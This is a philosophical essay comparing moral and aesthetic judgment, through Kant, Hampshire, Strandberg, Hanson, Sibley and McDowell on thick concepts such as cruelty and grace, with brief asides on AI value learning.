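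Kant thought that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree, and says they lack taste if they don't. He thought it would be laughable for a man to defend his opinion of a concert by saying that it was beautiful "for me". His explanation starts from disinterestedness. A person who notices that his pleasure does not depend on any desire of his own can find nothing peculiar to himself that would explain it, so he must suppose that it comes from something he shares with everyone.

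This step looks weak, because a pleasure can have a private cause that isn't a desire. Someone who grew up beside a pine forest may delight in a certain dark green without wanting anything, and has no right to expect the same delight from people who grew up by the sea. Kant tried to justify the step with a theory that pleasure in beauty arises when imagination and understanding, which all humans have, play freely in harmony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that theory highly controversial and not particularly plausible.

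Moral judgments, like judgments of taste, demand agreement, but Kant thought moral judgments could support the demand with a principle. A judgment of taste concerns a particular object, such as a rose, that the judge has to see. "Roses in general are beautiful" only sums up many such judgments, so it can't oblige anyone to admire the next rose. A moral principle against humiliating people for amusement, however, already applies to jokes that nobody has heard yet. If Kant is right, sound moral judgments should have rules behind them, while no number of judgments about beauty will add up to a rule. An AI designer could then hope to state the moral rules, or at least to check a model's behaviour against them.

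The last contrast concerns freedom. Kant thought that only pleasure in beauty is free, because neither appetite nor reason compels it. A starving man eats whatever is edible, so we learn whether he has taste only once he is full. Duty also removes the choice, because where the moral law commands, we are no longer free to favour one thing over another. A person can have polished manners without goodwill, and can admire fine conduct as he admires fine prose. Kant says that this sort of moral taste "only plays with the objects of satisfaction" without committing itself to any of them. Hutcheson had asked gentlemen with a taste for painting to recognise a similar taste for beauty in characters, but Kant would have replied that a gentleman could have plenty of that taste and still lack virtue.

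Kant also tried to explain the sentimentalists' mistake, which he compared to an optical illusion, as Shortt (2018) reports in *Practical Beauty*. In Kant's view, a person does the right thing because reason requires it, feels pleasure as a result, and then mistakes the pleasure for the cause. This contradicts the claim about process. Introspection is unlikely to settle which account is right, because a person would notice the same pleasure on either one.

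Kant claimed that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it neither comes from satisfying an existing desire nor creates a new one. The first part seems right, but the second is less clear, since people who love a song usually want to hear it again. Kant allowed that we have general reasons to want beautiful things around us, but denied that the pleasure alone produces this desire. Nietzsche thought that a pleasure cut off from a person's particular passions was neither realistic nor desirable. If Kant is wrong about the second part, beauty and goodness both involve desire, and the first contrast is weaker. The contrast with duty remains, because wanting to hear a song again doesn't oblige anyone to play it.

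### Beauty as a symbol of morality

Kant nonetheless called beauty the symbol of the morally good. He used "symbol" in a technical sense, to mean something that represents an idea indirectly because we think about the two in a similar way. Symbols let us picture certain ideas of reason for which nothing we see or hear can be an adequate example. For instance, people picture a despotic state as a hand-mill. The two don't look alike, but we think of each as a mechanism driven by a single will. A monarchy that governs by law is better pictured as a living body.

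Kant lists four likenesses between beauty and moral goodness and notes a difference within each. Both please immediately, but beauty pleases through our experience of a thing and goodness through a concept. Neither pleasure depends on a prior interest, though moral judgment produces an interest. Both join freedom with law. When we enjoy beauty, the imagination is free yet suits the understanding's need for order, while in morality the will is free yet agrees with itself under universal laws of reason. Both judgments claim to hold for everyone, but only the moral one can appeal to a universal concept.

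Kant found traces of the analogy between beauty and morality in ordinary speech, as when people call trees majestic or colours innocent. He also thought that taste makes it easier to pass from the charms of the senses to a settled moral interest, and that developing one's moral ideas and feelings is the best preparation for taste. He offers little support for these claims about how people develop besides the analogy.

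Kant holds that beauty is a symbol of morality, in the way that a hand-mill can be a symbol of a despotic state. A symbol need not be the same kind of thing as what it symbolizes, so his doctrine does not support Herbart's view that moral judgment is a kind of aesthetic judgment. It lends a little support to the claim about process, since the two judgments involve a similar pattern of reflection, but it conflicts with the claims about status and justification. Shortt attributes this to status. On his reading, beauty can be only a symbol of morality for Kant because judgments of beauty are subjective and moral judgments are objective.

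One of Kant's remarks doesn't fit this division. He says that we can claim everyone's agreement about beauty only because beauty is the symbol of the morally good. This would mean that aesthetic judgment gets its authority from morality. Earlier in the book he had derived this claim to agreement from disinterestedness, and it isn't obvious how to reconcile the two derivations.

### Hampshire on problems nobody chose

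The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire restated the contrast with duty without relying on Kant's psychology. In "Logic and Appreciation", an essay from the 1950s, he argued that we face moral problems whether we like it or not, while works of art are gratuitous. A nurse with two patients and one free bed has to make a choice, even if it is to leave the bed empty. A composer doesn't have to write a quartet. He sets his own problem, and he leaves no question unanswered if he never writes the piece. His listeners don't have to rank it against another quartet either, since they can enjoy both.

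Hampshire concluded that someone who must act needs general principles, because she has to choose between options and defend her choice, and the defence will commit her to acting similarly in similar cases. He thought a critic doesn't have to reach a decision, and that the critic's job is to get people to notice what is in a particular work. Peters names Hampshire, along with Frank Sibley, Arnold Isenberg and Margaret MacDonald, among the philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s who denied that critics derive their reasons from general standards.

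Walker, in *'Moral' versus 'Aesthetic'*, uses the same contrast to explain why most people think children must have a moral education but are less inclined to make aesthetic education compulsory. Everyone has to act, but nobody has to create art or look at it. Walker also notes that excuse and mitigation, which resemble legal notions, matter less in aesthetics. A driver who hits a cyclist can plead that the sun was in his eyes, but the same plea does very little for a painter who has produced a dull landscape.

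Supererogation, doing good beyond what duty requires, is a difficult case for Hampshire. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger does something morally admirable that nobody could have demanded, so her act is as optional as the quartet. Walker suggests that aesthetic taste and skill resemble the supererogatory, since neither involves obligation. Being unavoidable may therefore be a distinguishing feature of duty, but not of morality as a whole.

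Hampshire can partly answer that the donor, though she could have declined, did not invent the problem, because the stranger's kidneys were failing before she heard of him, whereas a composer's problem usually does not exist until he takes it up. Hampshire can then still claim that moral problems come from outside, but not that we are always under pressure to solve them. The link with general principles is also weaker, since the donor doesn't owe anyone an explanation of why she helped this stranger and not another.

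Public architecture also poses a problem for Hampshire's distinction, because an aesthetic judgment about a building can have nearly every feature he reserved for moral judgments. The architect of the car park had a brief, a budget and a site, and the town needed parking. People who live opposite can't avoid seeing the building, whereas they could leave a gallery. A planning committee with the power to refuse a design for its appearance must decide by a certain date, give grounds that the applicant can challenge, and treat the next applicant by the same standard.

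Hampshire could say that only the practical side of the building is unavoidable and that its beauty is an extra. But the two are hard to separate in architecture, because people admire a good station partly for how well it handles a crowd. Small decisions raise the same difficulty, since anyone who moves into an unpainted flat has to live with walls of some colour.

There are also moral judgments that require no action. For example, a reader can decide that Brutus was right to kill Caesar without solving any practical problem. These cases suggest that Hampshire found a real difference but described it slightly wrongly. The difference is between verdicts that somebody must act on, in ways that burden other people, and verdicts that change nothing. Most moral verdicts are of the first kind and most aesthetic verdicts are of the second, but there are many exceptions.

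His argument therefore bears mainly on how judgments are justified. It leaves open whether the process of judging differs, because the nurse and the concert-goer might both be relying on trained feeling. It also doesn't lower the status of aesthetic verdicts, since mathematicians choose many of their own problems too, and their proofs are still right or wrong.

### Strandberg's two schemes

Strandberg uses the difference between acting and looking to argue that moral and aesthetic verdicts have different structures. The argument begins from the four features they share: disagreement, motivation, argumentation and categoricity, Strandberg's name for the possibility of being mistaken whatever one feels. Many philosophers have tried to explain all four by comparing values with colours. An object is red if and only if it has properties that would make it look red to a person with normal sight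 in daylight. In plain words, the general scheme is this:

A thing has a certain value exactly when its features would produce a particular response in a particular sort of person under particular conditions.

This is a dispositional analysis, because it explains a value as a disposition to produce a response. On this account, the value of *Guernica* is its disposition to give a fulfilling experience to an ideally sensitive and knowledgeable viewer, in conditions that include decent light. The rightness of an act is its disposition to gain the approval of a fully informed, benevolent and impartial observer. Hume's true judges would fit this analysis well.

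The ideal observer theory seems to explain the features that moral and aesthetic judgments share. We disagree because few of us are ideal observers, and our verdicts motivate us to the extent that we resemble one. My reaction can be mistaken because the ideal observer's reaction is the standard. We can argue about whether a painting has the qualities a critic sees in it, or whether the critic is qualified.

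Strandberg accepts this analysis for aesthetic value but rejects it for morality, arguing that it misdescribes moral motivation. Suppose a passer-by finds a child alone and crying. The child's situation moves her to help, and the right act is the comforting that follows. The analysis wrongly treats the right act itself as what elicits the response. It also assigns the response to someone who observes the act, rather than to the woman who has to perform it. Finally, it connects moral verdicts with motivation only in ideal observers, although we expect any reasonably decent person who sees that she ought to help to feel some inclination to do so.

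A defender of the scheme might say that the passer-by wants an ideal observer to approve of her. Strandberg replies that people do not usually comfort children for that reason. The defender could instead make the observer a morally improved version of the passer-by. It is still odd to suppose that she helps in order to please her better self, but this version contains a useful idea. We can forget about approval and ask what the better self would want to do in her place. This leads to a different scheme for morality:

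An act has a certain value exactly when a particular sort of person, placed in the situation, would respond to the act in a particular way because of the situation's features.

Comforting the child is therefore right if and only if the child's distress would move an ideal moral agent in that situation to comfort the child. The original scheme still works for art, because *Guernica* both has the value and produces the experience that leads the viewer to seek out more paintings like it. Strandberg concludes that the comparison with colour applies to aesthetics rather than ethics, although moral philosophers made it famous.

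The argument depends on which motives we count. Strandberg considers only the wish for further experiences of the same kind, which is naturally an observer's wish. A person dressing for a date has a different aesthetic motive, which Strandberg treats as irrelevant. But a painter may see that the left side of an unfinished canvas needs some red. The canvas requires an action, as the crying child does, and the finished picture comes later. The moral scheme seems to describe the painter better than the aesthetic one does.

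The moral scheme has a similar problem with onlookers. A reader who hears what Verres did as governor is indignant at the acts themselves. Under the scheme, the acts were wrong because an ideal agent in his position would have wanted to do something else. But the scheme doesn't describe the reader's indignation, which looks much like an observer's response.

Shortt deals with both exceptions by arguing that looking comes first in aesthetics and acting comes first in morals, even though each field contains both. Even painters step back from their work to find out what is wrong with it. We don't think less of people who cannot paint, but we would find something amiss in a person whom no sunset or birdsong ever moved. Morality mainly requires us to behave well. Connoisseurs without artistic talent are familiar, but it is hard to imagine someone who consistently sets himself good ends and yet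 can't judge what other people do. On this view, philosophers who compare the spectator of a kind act with the spectator of a painting are comparing a secondary kind of moral judgment with the primary kind of aesthetic judgment. The painter and the reader of Cicero would then be genuine but secondary cases.

Strandberg's argument has only limited bearing on the claim about status. Both schemes are compatible with realism, because the ideal viewer or agent may be someone who sees value that really exists. Moral and aesthetic judgments could therefore differ in structure and still be equally objective. The argument does not affect the claim about process, because the same sort of quick feeling could move both the passer-by and the gallery visitor.

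In value learning, an annotator who compares two finished answers is an observer, while a model that has to reply to a distressed user is closer to the passer-by. If Strandberg is right about morality, approval of finished answers is an indirect guide to what a good agent would do. It may still be reliable, since Strandberg grants that a morally perfect person would approve of the same acts she would want to perform.

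### Hanson on realism about beauty

Strandberg's schemes leave largely open whether moral facts are more objective than aesthetic ones, a question Hanson takes up directly. She defines realism as the view that there are facts of the relevant kind, moral or aesthetic, and that nobody's attitudes make them so, not even those of ideal observers. She argues against the asymmetry claim, which holds that realism is more defensible for morality than for beauty. Philosophers rarely argue for this claim, so she assembles five arguments on their behalf and tries to show that all of them fail.

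According to one argument, beauty depends on colours and sounds, which exist only in relation to minds. Hanson grants the point about colours and sounds for the sake of argument, but replies that wrongness depends on minds too. Moral realists accept that a sharp remark may be wrong because it hurt someone's feelings. They deny only that it is wrong because onlookers disapprove of it. Similarly, colours might contribute to a painting's beauty without any viewer's pleasure making the painting beautiful.

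Kant suggests a variation on this argument. He thought that beauty exists only for beings who are both animal and rational, while the good concerns every rational being. A mind without senses could understand that the joke humiliated the colleague, but it couldn't find the car park ugly. Hanson's general approach suggests that such a mind would lack access to the facts that make the car park ugly, just as a guest who arrived late lacks access to what made the joke cruel. The mind's inability to detect the ugliness wouldn't show that the ugliness depends on those who can detect it.

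Another argument appeals to the popular theory that being beautiful is just a matter of pleasing suitable observers. If that theory is true, realism about beauty is false. But the theory is itself a form of anti-realism, so it needs independent support, and Hanson finds remarkably little in the literature. The fact that beauty usually pleases people isn't enough, because people also usually approve of goodness, and moral realists don't see that as a problem.

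The other three arguments start from the way people judge, and all aim to show that aesthetic judgment, unlike moral judgment, must involve a feeling. Hanson first questions how obvious this is. Unlike "It's true but I don't believe it," the sentence "It's beautiful but I don't like it" does not sound close to contradictory. If anything, it sounds better than "It's morally good but I don't approve of it."

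The argument from descriptions rests on the fact that an accurate account of what somebody did is often enough for a moral verdict. But nobody can tell that a painting is beautiful from hearing that it is impressionist, mostly blue, and shows three figures outdoors. Defenders of the asymmetry say this is because judging beauty requires a special pleasure that only the painting can give. Hanson has a simpler explanation. Any verdict should respond to the features that matter, and words are bad at conveying how a thing looks. Photographs convey this well, so people can judge a building from a photograph. But a photograph of one person tripping another is a poor basis for a moral verdict, since it doesn't show whether the fall was an accident or a prank. The beauty of some things, such as proofs and chess moves, can also be conveyed quite well in words.

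According to the argument from acquaintance, we must experience a thing for ourselves to judge it beautiful. She answers this in much the same way. If a photograph or a musical score is enough, then we only need to know the thing's relevant features, and moral judgment also requires knowing the relevant features of what we judge.

Hanson concedes more to the argument from principles. Most people agree that lying counts against an act and that keeping a promise counts in its favour, but there is no generally accepted list of this kind for beauty. She denies that this makes aesthetic judgment a matter of feeling. We recognise a friend's face from the brows and nose without applying a rule about noses, and recognition isn't an emotion. We may detect beauty similarly. Some philosophers also hold that moral judgment works without principles, and many of them are moral realists.

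Hanson suspects that people accept the asymmetry partly because moral mistakes usually matter more than aesthetic ones. That is no reason to think moral facts are more objective. There is plainly a fact about how many paper clips are in her desk drawer, for example, even though the number hardly matters.

Hanson's replies are persuasive where the supposed contrast concerns access to the facts, but less persuasive against the view that beauty consists in pleasing. Many people can see how slavery could be wrong in a world where everyone approves of it. They find it harder to see how a city could be beautiful if no possible observer, however sensitive, could enjoy it. Hanson knows that people tend to disbelieve realism about beauty. Their disbelief may be only a habit, but it may also reflect what they mean by "beautiful", and none of the five arguments quite captures it.

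Hanson claims only to have shifted the burden of proof onto those who think moral and aesthetic verdicts differ in status. If she succeeds, the view that they have the same status is more credible than most philosophers suppose. Relativists and realists could both welcome her conclusion, since it doesn't settle how objective either kind of verdict is.

### Are these definite kinds of judgment?

All these arguments assume that we can tell moral judgments from aesthetic ones. Subject matter doesn't distinguish them, since people can judge the same film or bridge both morally and aesthetically. Came accepts this overlap. He also thinks that the properties people ascribe, such as cruelty or elegance, are signs of the distinction but don't constitute it. In his view, the difference lies in the nature of the two kinds of judgment, and philosophers should look for it in how people ordinarily make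 them.

Walker groups the differences between moral and aesthetic judgment under nine headings and the resemblances under three, but he repeatedly says that the distinctions aren't sharp. For example, moral attitudes are limited to persons, their characters and situations involving voluntary action, while people can take an aesthetic attitude to anything. But people also judge actions aesthetically. Walker concludes that no single feature identifies moral judgment or separates it from aesthetic judgment.

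Walker also makes a speculative suggestion that would support the claim about process. Before anyone can evaluate a situation, she has to attend to it, make distinctions and appreciate its details. The guest at the party, for example, had to notice the colleague's red face before she could condemn the joke. Walker is tempted to call this an aesthetic stage within moral judgment, and says it may be the most important part. If he is right, moral judgment would involve something aesthetic, but the verdict itself would not be an aesthetic one.

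Sackris and Larsen go further and doubt that moral judgment is a distinct type of judgment at all. Definitions of moral judgment easily run into counterexamples. If moral judgments are the ones that move us to act, a depressed man who knows he should visit his mother but feels no motivation to go has not made one. If they are the ones that claim everyone's agreement, judgments about arithmetic are moral too. If they are the ones about harm, people who condemn a harmless act are not judging morally, even if they think they are.

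The modern notion of the aesthetic has critics too, including George Dickie, Ted Cohen and Peter Kivy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Monroe Beardsley had tried to define aesthetic experience by its unity, intensity and complexity. Dickie objected that an experience can be aesthetic without these features. The features don't seem to be sufficient either, since watching a close football match may be more unified, intense and complex than looking at most watercolours.

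If these critics are right, moral judgments share no essence that could set them all apart from aesthetic judgments, as Kant thought, or make them all a kind of aesthetic judgment, as Herbart thought. Typical moral and aesthetic judgments could still differ, even if some cases are borderline. But evidence about how people make moral judgments would have to concern particular judgments. For example, revulsion at incest might work much like revulsion at an ugly carpet, while a judgment about fair wages works differently from both.

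### Tastes as objects of moral judgment

srconstantin reverses Herbart's view and argues that tastes reveal a person's priorities. If so, people can judge tastes morally, and a person may have reason to change what she likes.

Ordinary criticism offers some support for this. We blame the man who told the joke, but we may also think worse of a guest who found it delightful, even if she kept a straight face. We would react similarly to someone who admired the spectacle of gladiators killing each other. Kant thought that Rousseau's complaint about the palace had nothing to do with whether the palace was beautiful. On srconstantin's view, the complaint may still be relevant, because a visitor who admires the palace without thinking of the labourers may be showing which people she tends to overlook.

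Kant and srconstantin can both be right, because they are judging different things. Rousseau's complaint can count against the palace's builders, and perhaps its admirers, without making the palace less beautiful. We also blame people for some beliefs, as when a juror decides that a defendant is guilty because of the defendant's accent. The juror's belief is still about what the defendant did, and blaming the juror for it doesn't turn it into a moral judgment. Similarly, a taste can deserve moral criticism while the verdict it produces remains aesthetic.

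The argument therefore does not show that aesthetic judgment is a kind of moral judgment, but it does add to the claim about justification by suggesting that people may have to justify some tastes and not others. Someone who enjoys other people's humiliation may owe them an explanation, or an effort to lose that taste, while someone who prefers sad songs to cheerful ones does not have to explain the preference to anyone.

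## Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

"Right", "wrong" and "beautiful" are very general words. The guest at the party used a narrower one when she called the joke cruel. Calling it wrong would have condemned it without describing it, but "cruel" also gives a rough idea of what the man did, since a false tax return can be wrong but can hardly be cruel. Aesthetic words differ in the same way. "Garish" is narrower than "ugly" because only something bright or showy can be garish.

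The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that facts about the world guide how people apply these concepts, and that the concepts also guide action, because the fact that an act is cruel often gives somebody a reason to stop it. In his view, thin concepts such as wrongness only guide action. Many moral realists reject this way of distinguishing the two, since they think facts also guide the use of "wrong". Thick concepts also occur outside morality. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, lists "graceful" alongside "brutality", "courage" and "lewd".

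Frank Sibley argued that nobody can apply aesthetic words like "graceful" by following a rule, and John McDowell argued much the same about words for virtues. Both concluded that using such words well takes a kind of sensitivity.

### Sibley on grace and garishness

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can notice that a painting is mostly pale blue or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Noticing that it is serene or lacks balance also takes taste, by which he means a cultivated ability to discern such qualities, not personal liking.

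Grace always depends on features that anyone could notice. A critic who calls a drawing graceful might point to a particular curve to explain why. But Sibley holds that no set of such features guarantees that the word applies. He contrasts "graceful" with "lazy". Nobody can list everything that makes a person lazy, but if a man leaves his work unfinished, stays in bed until noon and lets his friends carry his suitcases, at some point we can't deny that he is lazy. But someone who hears that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled can still wonder whether it is delicate, because it might be insipid.

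Some features can rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a painting done entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. Some features also typically count only for a word or only against it. We say that a dancer is graceful because she is so light, or in spite of her heavy build, and the reverse would sound odd. But lightness, slimness and pale colour are as typical of anaemic things as of delicate ones.

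Sibley also contrasts grace with the legal concept of a contract. A lawyer who knows that there was an offer and an acceptance, and no fraud, duress or anything similar, knows that there is a contract. But someone who knows that a vase has every feature typical of grace, and none that counts against it, still doesn't know that it is graceful. He thinks a more exact description wouldn't help, because the same shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

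To show what is missing, he imagines a man without taste who hides the fact by working out rules from other people's verdicts. The man is often right, but a slight change in an object could upset his calculations. A prankster could tell him that a clumsy vase was delicate, and explain why, without his noticing the trick. The man can only guess that something is delicate because he can't see it for himself. Experiments could partly settle whether an AI model that has learned from many human verdicts is in the same position.

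Sibley admits exceptions, which he thinks are rare and mostly involve negative words. For example, a face with one eye missing, the other red and rheumy, and a nose covered in warts may have to be ugly. That the exceptions are mostly negative could matter when we compare grace with cruelty.

Peters (2005), in *Evaluative Standards in Art Criticism*, suggests why one feature can count both for and against a work. She argues that simplicity is a merit in some late Schubert partly because it responds to a tradition that favoured complexity. If so, a critic might be able to state a general standard after all, as long as it included how a work relates to earlier ones. But Peters is discussing what makes a work good overall, which Sibley treats as a separate question from what makes it graceful.

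Critics can persuade people without proofs. They point out how small Icarus is in Breughel's painting, and that the ploughman keeps working as he falls. They try one metaphor after another, suggest comparisons, repeat themselves and wave their arms. Sibley observes that adults teach children aesthetic words by the same methods, usually starting with roses and sunsets. People can argue about cruelty this way too, as when the guest tells her husband to imagine the colleague's face. But Sibley does not extend his thesis to character. He groups "courageous" with "lazy" and "intelligent" as words we apply to people because of what they do.

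### McDowell's outsider

McDowell thought that virtue also involves something like perception. *Virtue and Reason* describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A lioness defends her cubs from instinct, but a kind person helps because she notices that someone needs it. McDowell counts what she notices this way as knowledge, because her sensitivity is reliable.

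In a paper from 1981, he argued against philosophers who divide a moral concept into a neutral description and an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in steps, which look like this when we apply them to cruelty:

1. Suppose that "cruel" combines a neutral description, which fits all cruel acts and nothing else, with an attitude against whatever fits it.
2. A person could then learn the description alone and use it to pick out cruel acts, including new ones, without trying to understand why anyone objects to them.
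3. Nobody could do that.
4. Therefore "cruel" does not combine such a description with an attitude.

The outsider in step 2 doesn't have to share the community's feelings. McDowell thought an anthropologist could use a word correctly while rejecting the values behind it, but she would have to try to see the point of those values.

Step 3 is the controversial one. Margaret Little supports it with examples that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. It may be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget to put a friend on the guest list, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Simon Kirchin adds an example in which the verdict changes as details are added. Refusing a child chocolate might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but if someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate. An outsider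 with only a list of past verdicts would not know how to judge the next case.

Philosophers often explain this by saying that cruelty is shapeless, meaning that cruel acts share no feature, describable in neutral terms, that sets them apart from other acts. On a weak reading, no neutral description of cruel acts is part of what "cruel" means, though researchers might still discover one, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. On a strong reading, no such description exists. Väyrynen argues that the conclusions philosophers usually draw from shapelessness require the strong reading.

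McDowell did not prove the strong reading. He pointed out that very different acts could all be cruel without sharing any neutral pattern, even if, as most philosophers agree, two acts alike in every neutral respect must be equally cruel. Kirchin claims only that, for all we know, shapelessness is true. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be reduced to simpler parts must accept shapelessness. She thinks they must then also accept holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. Sibley says much the same about colours in pictures.

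Väyrynen doubts that the difficulty of defining words like "cruel" and "graceful" has much to do with values. "Horse" and "red" are also hard to define, and it is hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without relying on the idea of pain. If "cruel" and "graceful" are hard to define only in the way that "horse" is, the difficulty is poor evidence of a special connection between morals and art.

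McDowell might accept the wider pattern, since he thought that even continuing a number series depends on inclinations people acquire in learning the rule. He could also say that a child can learn "horse" from examples without caring about horses, while an outsider can't learn "cruel" without some idea of why cruelty matters. This requirement seems a better basis for comparing cruelty with grace than the lack of a definition.

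### Can a thick concept be taken apart?

Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare thought that the description in a word like "cruel" could be separated from the evaluation. As *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* summarises their view, someone who calls an act cruel says that it has certain neutral qualities and expresses disapproval of it because of them. Hare thought that the description is more firmly attached to the word than the evaluation is. We would probably understand an admirer of free markets who began to use "selfish" as praise, but if he used it for people who give their money away, we would think he had misunderstood the word.

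Simon Blackburn argues that we have to separate a thick concept's description from its evaluation to criticise it. In his example, men who call grown women "cute" admire an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object to the admiration, we must be able to tell it apart from the manner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell's side could reply that the critic needs only a rough description of the manner, and that McDowell denies only that the word has an exact neutral equivalent.

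Hare's version is the most vulnerable to McDowell's argument, because nobody has produced the exact description it seems to need. Blackburn can avoid the argument because he doesn't think the meaning of a moral word fixes which natural facts make it apply. In his view, people have to make moral judgments to find that out, and bad people make them badly without misunderstanding the words.

Elstein and Hurka (2009) give a more ambitious reply in *From Thick to Thin*. They grant that an outsider couldn't apply the important thick concepts without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concepts irreducible. They think McDowell's argument rules out only the simplest kind of analysis, in which the description alone determines which cases the concept covers, and they propose two other kinds.

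In one kind of concept, the description gives only a general type of feature, and evaluation determines which specific features count. On this analysis, a distribution of wealth is just if it is good and if certain features of how it divides wealth make any distribution with those features good. An egalitarian and someone who wants to reward merit can disagree about which features these are while using the same concept. But neither could call helping a stranger distributively just without misusing the phrase.

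In the other kind of analysis, the description itself contains a thin evaluation. A courageous act is good because the person accepts harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, while a man who lets a robber kill him rather than give up a nickel is foolhardy. We have to judge what is worth dying for to tell courage from foolhardiness.

Elstein and Hurka treat cruelty similarly, in answer to an objection from Hilary Putnam. Putnam noted that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel. But a person who debauches a talented youngster to stop the talent from developing is cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that a cruel person causes something bad because he wants it or because he doesn't care. The surgeon fits neither description, and the loss of a great talent is bad even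 if it doesn't hurt.

This is a strong reply because it offers a simple explanation of why McDowell's outsider fails: he doesn't know what is bad for people. A defender of McDowell could answer that we learn what is bad from judgments about cruelty and courage, but Elstein and Hurka point out that this would get the explanation backwards. The Spartans' stand was courageous because Greek civilisation was worth saving, not the other way round.

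Pekka Väyrynen defends another view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He thinks "chaste" describes a kind of sexual restraint, and that the word usually conveys approval because everyone knows most people who use it approve of that restraint. On his view, the approval is normally part of the background to a conversation, not part of what the speaker asserts.

Linguistic evidence is mixed on whether evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "cruel" and "chaste." "That was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds contradictory, which suggests that badness is part of what "cruel" means. But people who reject the morality behind "chaste" avoid saying "Isolde is chaste," "Isolde isn't chaste," or "Is Isolde chaste?" The last two don't assert that she is chaste, so they shouldn't convey approval if approval were simply part of what a speaker asserts by calling someone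 chaste. A speaker can also say, apparently without contradiction, that the carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year.

If Väyrynen is right, thick words don't show that facts and values are inseparable. But his view is about how words convey approval, so it leaves open how people recognise cruelty or grace.

### Cruelty and grace side by side

Suppose a visitor who understands neither cruelty nor grace tries to learn both at an office party by listing examples of each. When someone imitates a colleague's stammer, he writes down that imitating a stammer is cruel. Later the colleague's sister does the same imitation, the colleague laughs harder than anyone, and nobody thinks her cruel. Then several people slip off to dinner after making sure the colleague won't hear about it, and another guest calls that cruel, although nobody imitated anything.

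His other list has the same problem. People might call a slim woman graceful when she dances slowly and lightly, but another woman who dances slowly and lightly might only look limp. A heavy man moving quickly across the floor might be the most graceful person in the room.

The visitor's lists fail in the same way, but it is easier to help him with cruelty. The guest can tell him to ask whom an act hurts, and whether the person who did it wanted to hurt them or didn't care. He could then judge many cases correctly, even from a description. The best comparable advice about grace might be to look for movement that seems effortless, but he would have to watch the dancers to use it.

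Sibley's claim was also stronger than McDowell's. McDowell denied that any neutral description fits all cruel acts and nothing else, but a neutral description could still be enough to establish that a particular act was cruel. "He imitated the stammer because he enjoyed seeing the man's distress" contains no obviously evaluative word, but anyone who accepts it and still wonders whether the act was cruel doesn't seem to understand cruelty. Sibley denied that, apart from rare exceptions, a neutral description is enough to establish even a single case of grace. So even if both philosophers are right, "cruel" is more like "lazy" than like "graceful" in this respect.

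Hanson might answer that words are bad at conveying how a dancer moves. That is probably part of the explanation, but Sibley thought the difficulty would remain even if we had a name or a sample for every shade and curve.

Elstein and Hurka's analysis of justice is also hard to adapt to grace. On the adapted version, a drawing is graceful if it is good and its lines have certain features that make anything with those features good. Sibley would reject this, because the curve that makes one drawing graceful can ruin another. A defender could count the whole arrangement of lines as the feature, but the analysis would then imply little more than that an exact copy of a graceful drawing is also graceful. Cruelty also involves harm, which would be bad even if a falling rock had caused it, while grace seems to have no corresponding component.

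### Colours and fitting responses

If people have no rule for deciding which things are graceful, they may simply see the grace, as they see that a book is red. Sibley finds this comparison natural but notes that people with perfect eyesight can miss grace, and that talking can help them see it, whereas we can't talk someone into seeing that a book is brown.

Hume compared vice with colour, and the comparison still appeals to philosophers who, like him, want to connect value with human responses. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) describes response-dependent properties as dispositions tied to human beings. Strandberg points out that philosophers draw opposite conclusions from the analogy. Those who follow Locke in denying that colours are real properties of objects infer that we project values onto the world, while those who think colours are real infer that values can be real too.

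Colour is an imperfect model for cruelty, because cruelty seems to deserve a certain response whether or not people actually have it. If everyone's eyes changed so that ripe tomatoes looked grey, we might say that tomatoes had become grey. But humiliating people who stammer would still be cruel even if everyone came to enjoy it.

David Wiggins used this idea in his essay "A Sensible Subjectivism?" According to a Japanese summary, he wanted to keep the link between values and human responses without accepting extreme relativism. On his view, an act is cruel if and only if it makes a certain kind of revulsion appropriate, namely the kind that suits cruelty. Wiggins knew this was circular, but he wanted only to show how a value and a feeling depend on each other, not to give a definition.

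Humour shows how such a pair might develop. People find that they laugh at some of the same things and call those things funny. Then they argue about whether a particular joke really is funny, pointing to features of it. These arguments change what they laugh at, which in turn changes what they mean by "funny". Eventually the property and the response come to fit each other so closely that nobody can fully explain one without mentioning the other. The guest's idea of cruelty could have developed this way alongside her revulsion at it, and her idea of grace alongside her delight in it.

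Critics can object that a circular account is uninformative. Strandberg replies that accounts of this general kind can still be informative about how a value, a response and a person are related.

A more serious difficulty is that Wiggins's account fits bad pairs as well as good ones. Elstein and Hurka report that Allan Gibbard analyses "lewd" in terms of a special feeling of shock and censure. Lewdness and that feeling presumably developed together, and many people think we would be better off without either.

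Williams imagined a very traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and never question them. He thought they could know that an act fell under one of their concepts, but that reflection could destroy this knowledge by leading them to give the concept up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they might instead keep the concept and stop using it to praise or condemn. In either case, they would have to ask whether the practice was good, and they couldn't determine that from the fact that a property and a response were well matched.

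### Species or common genus

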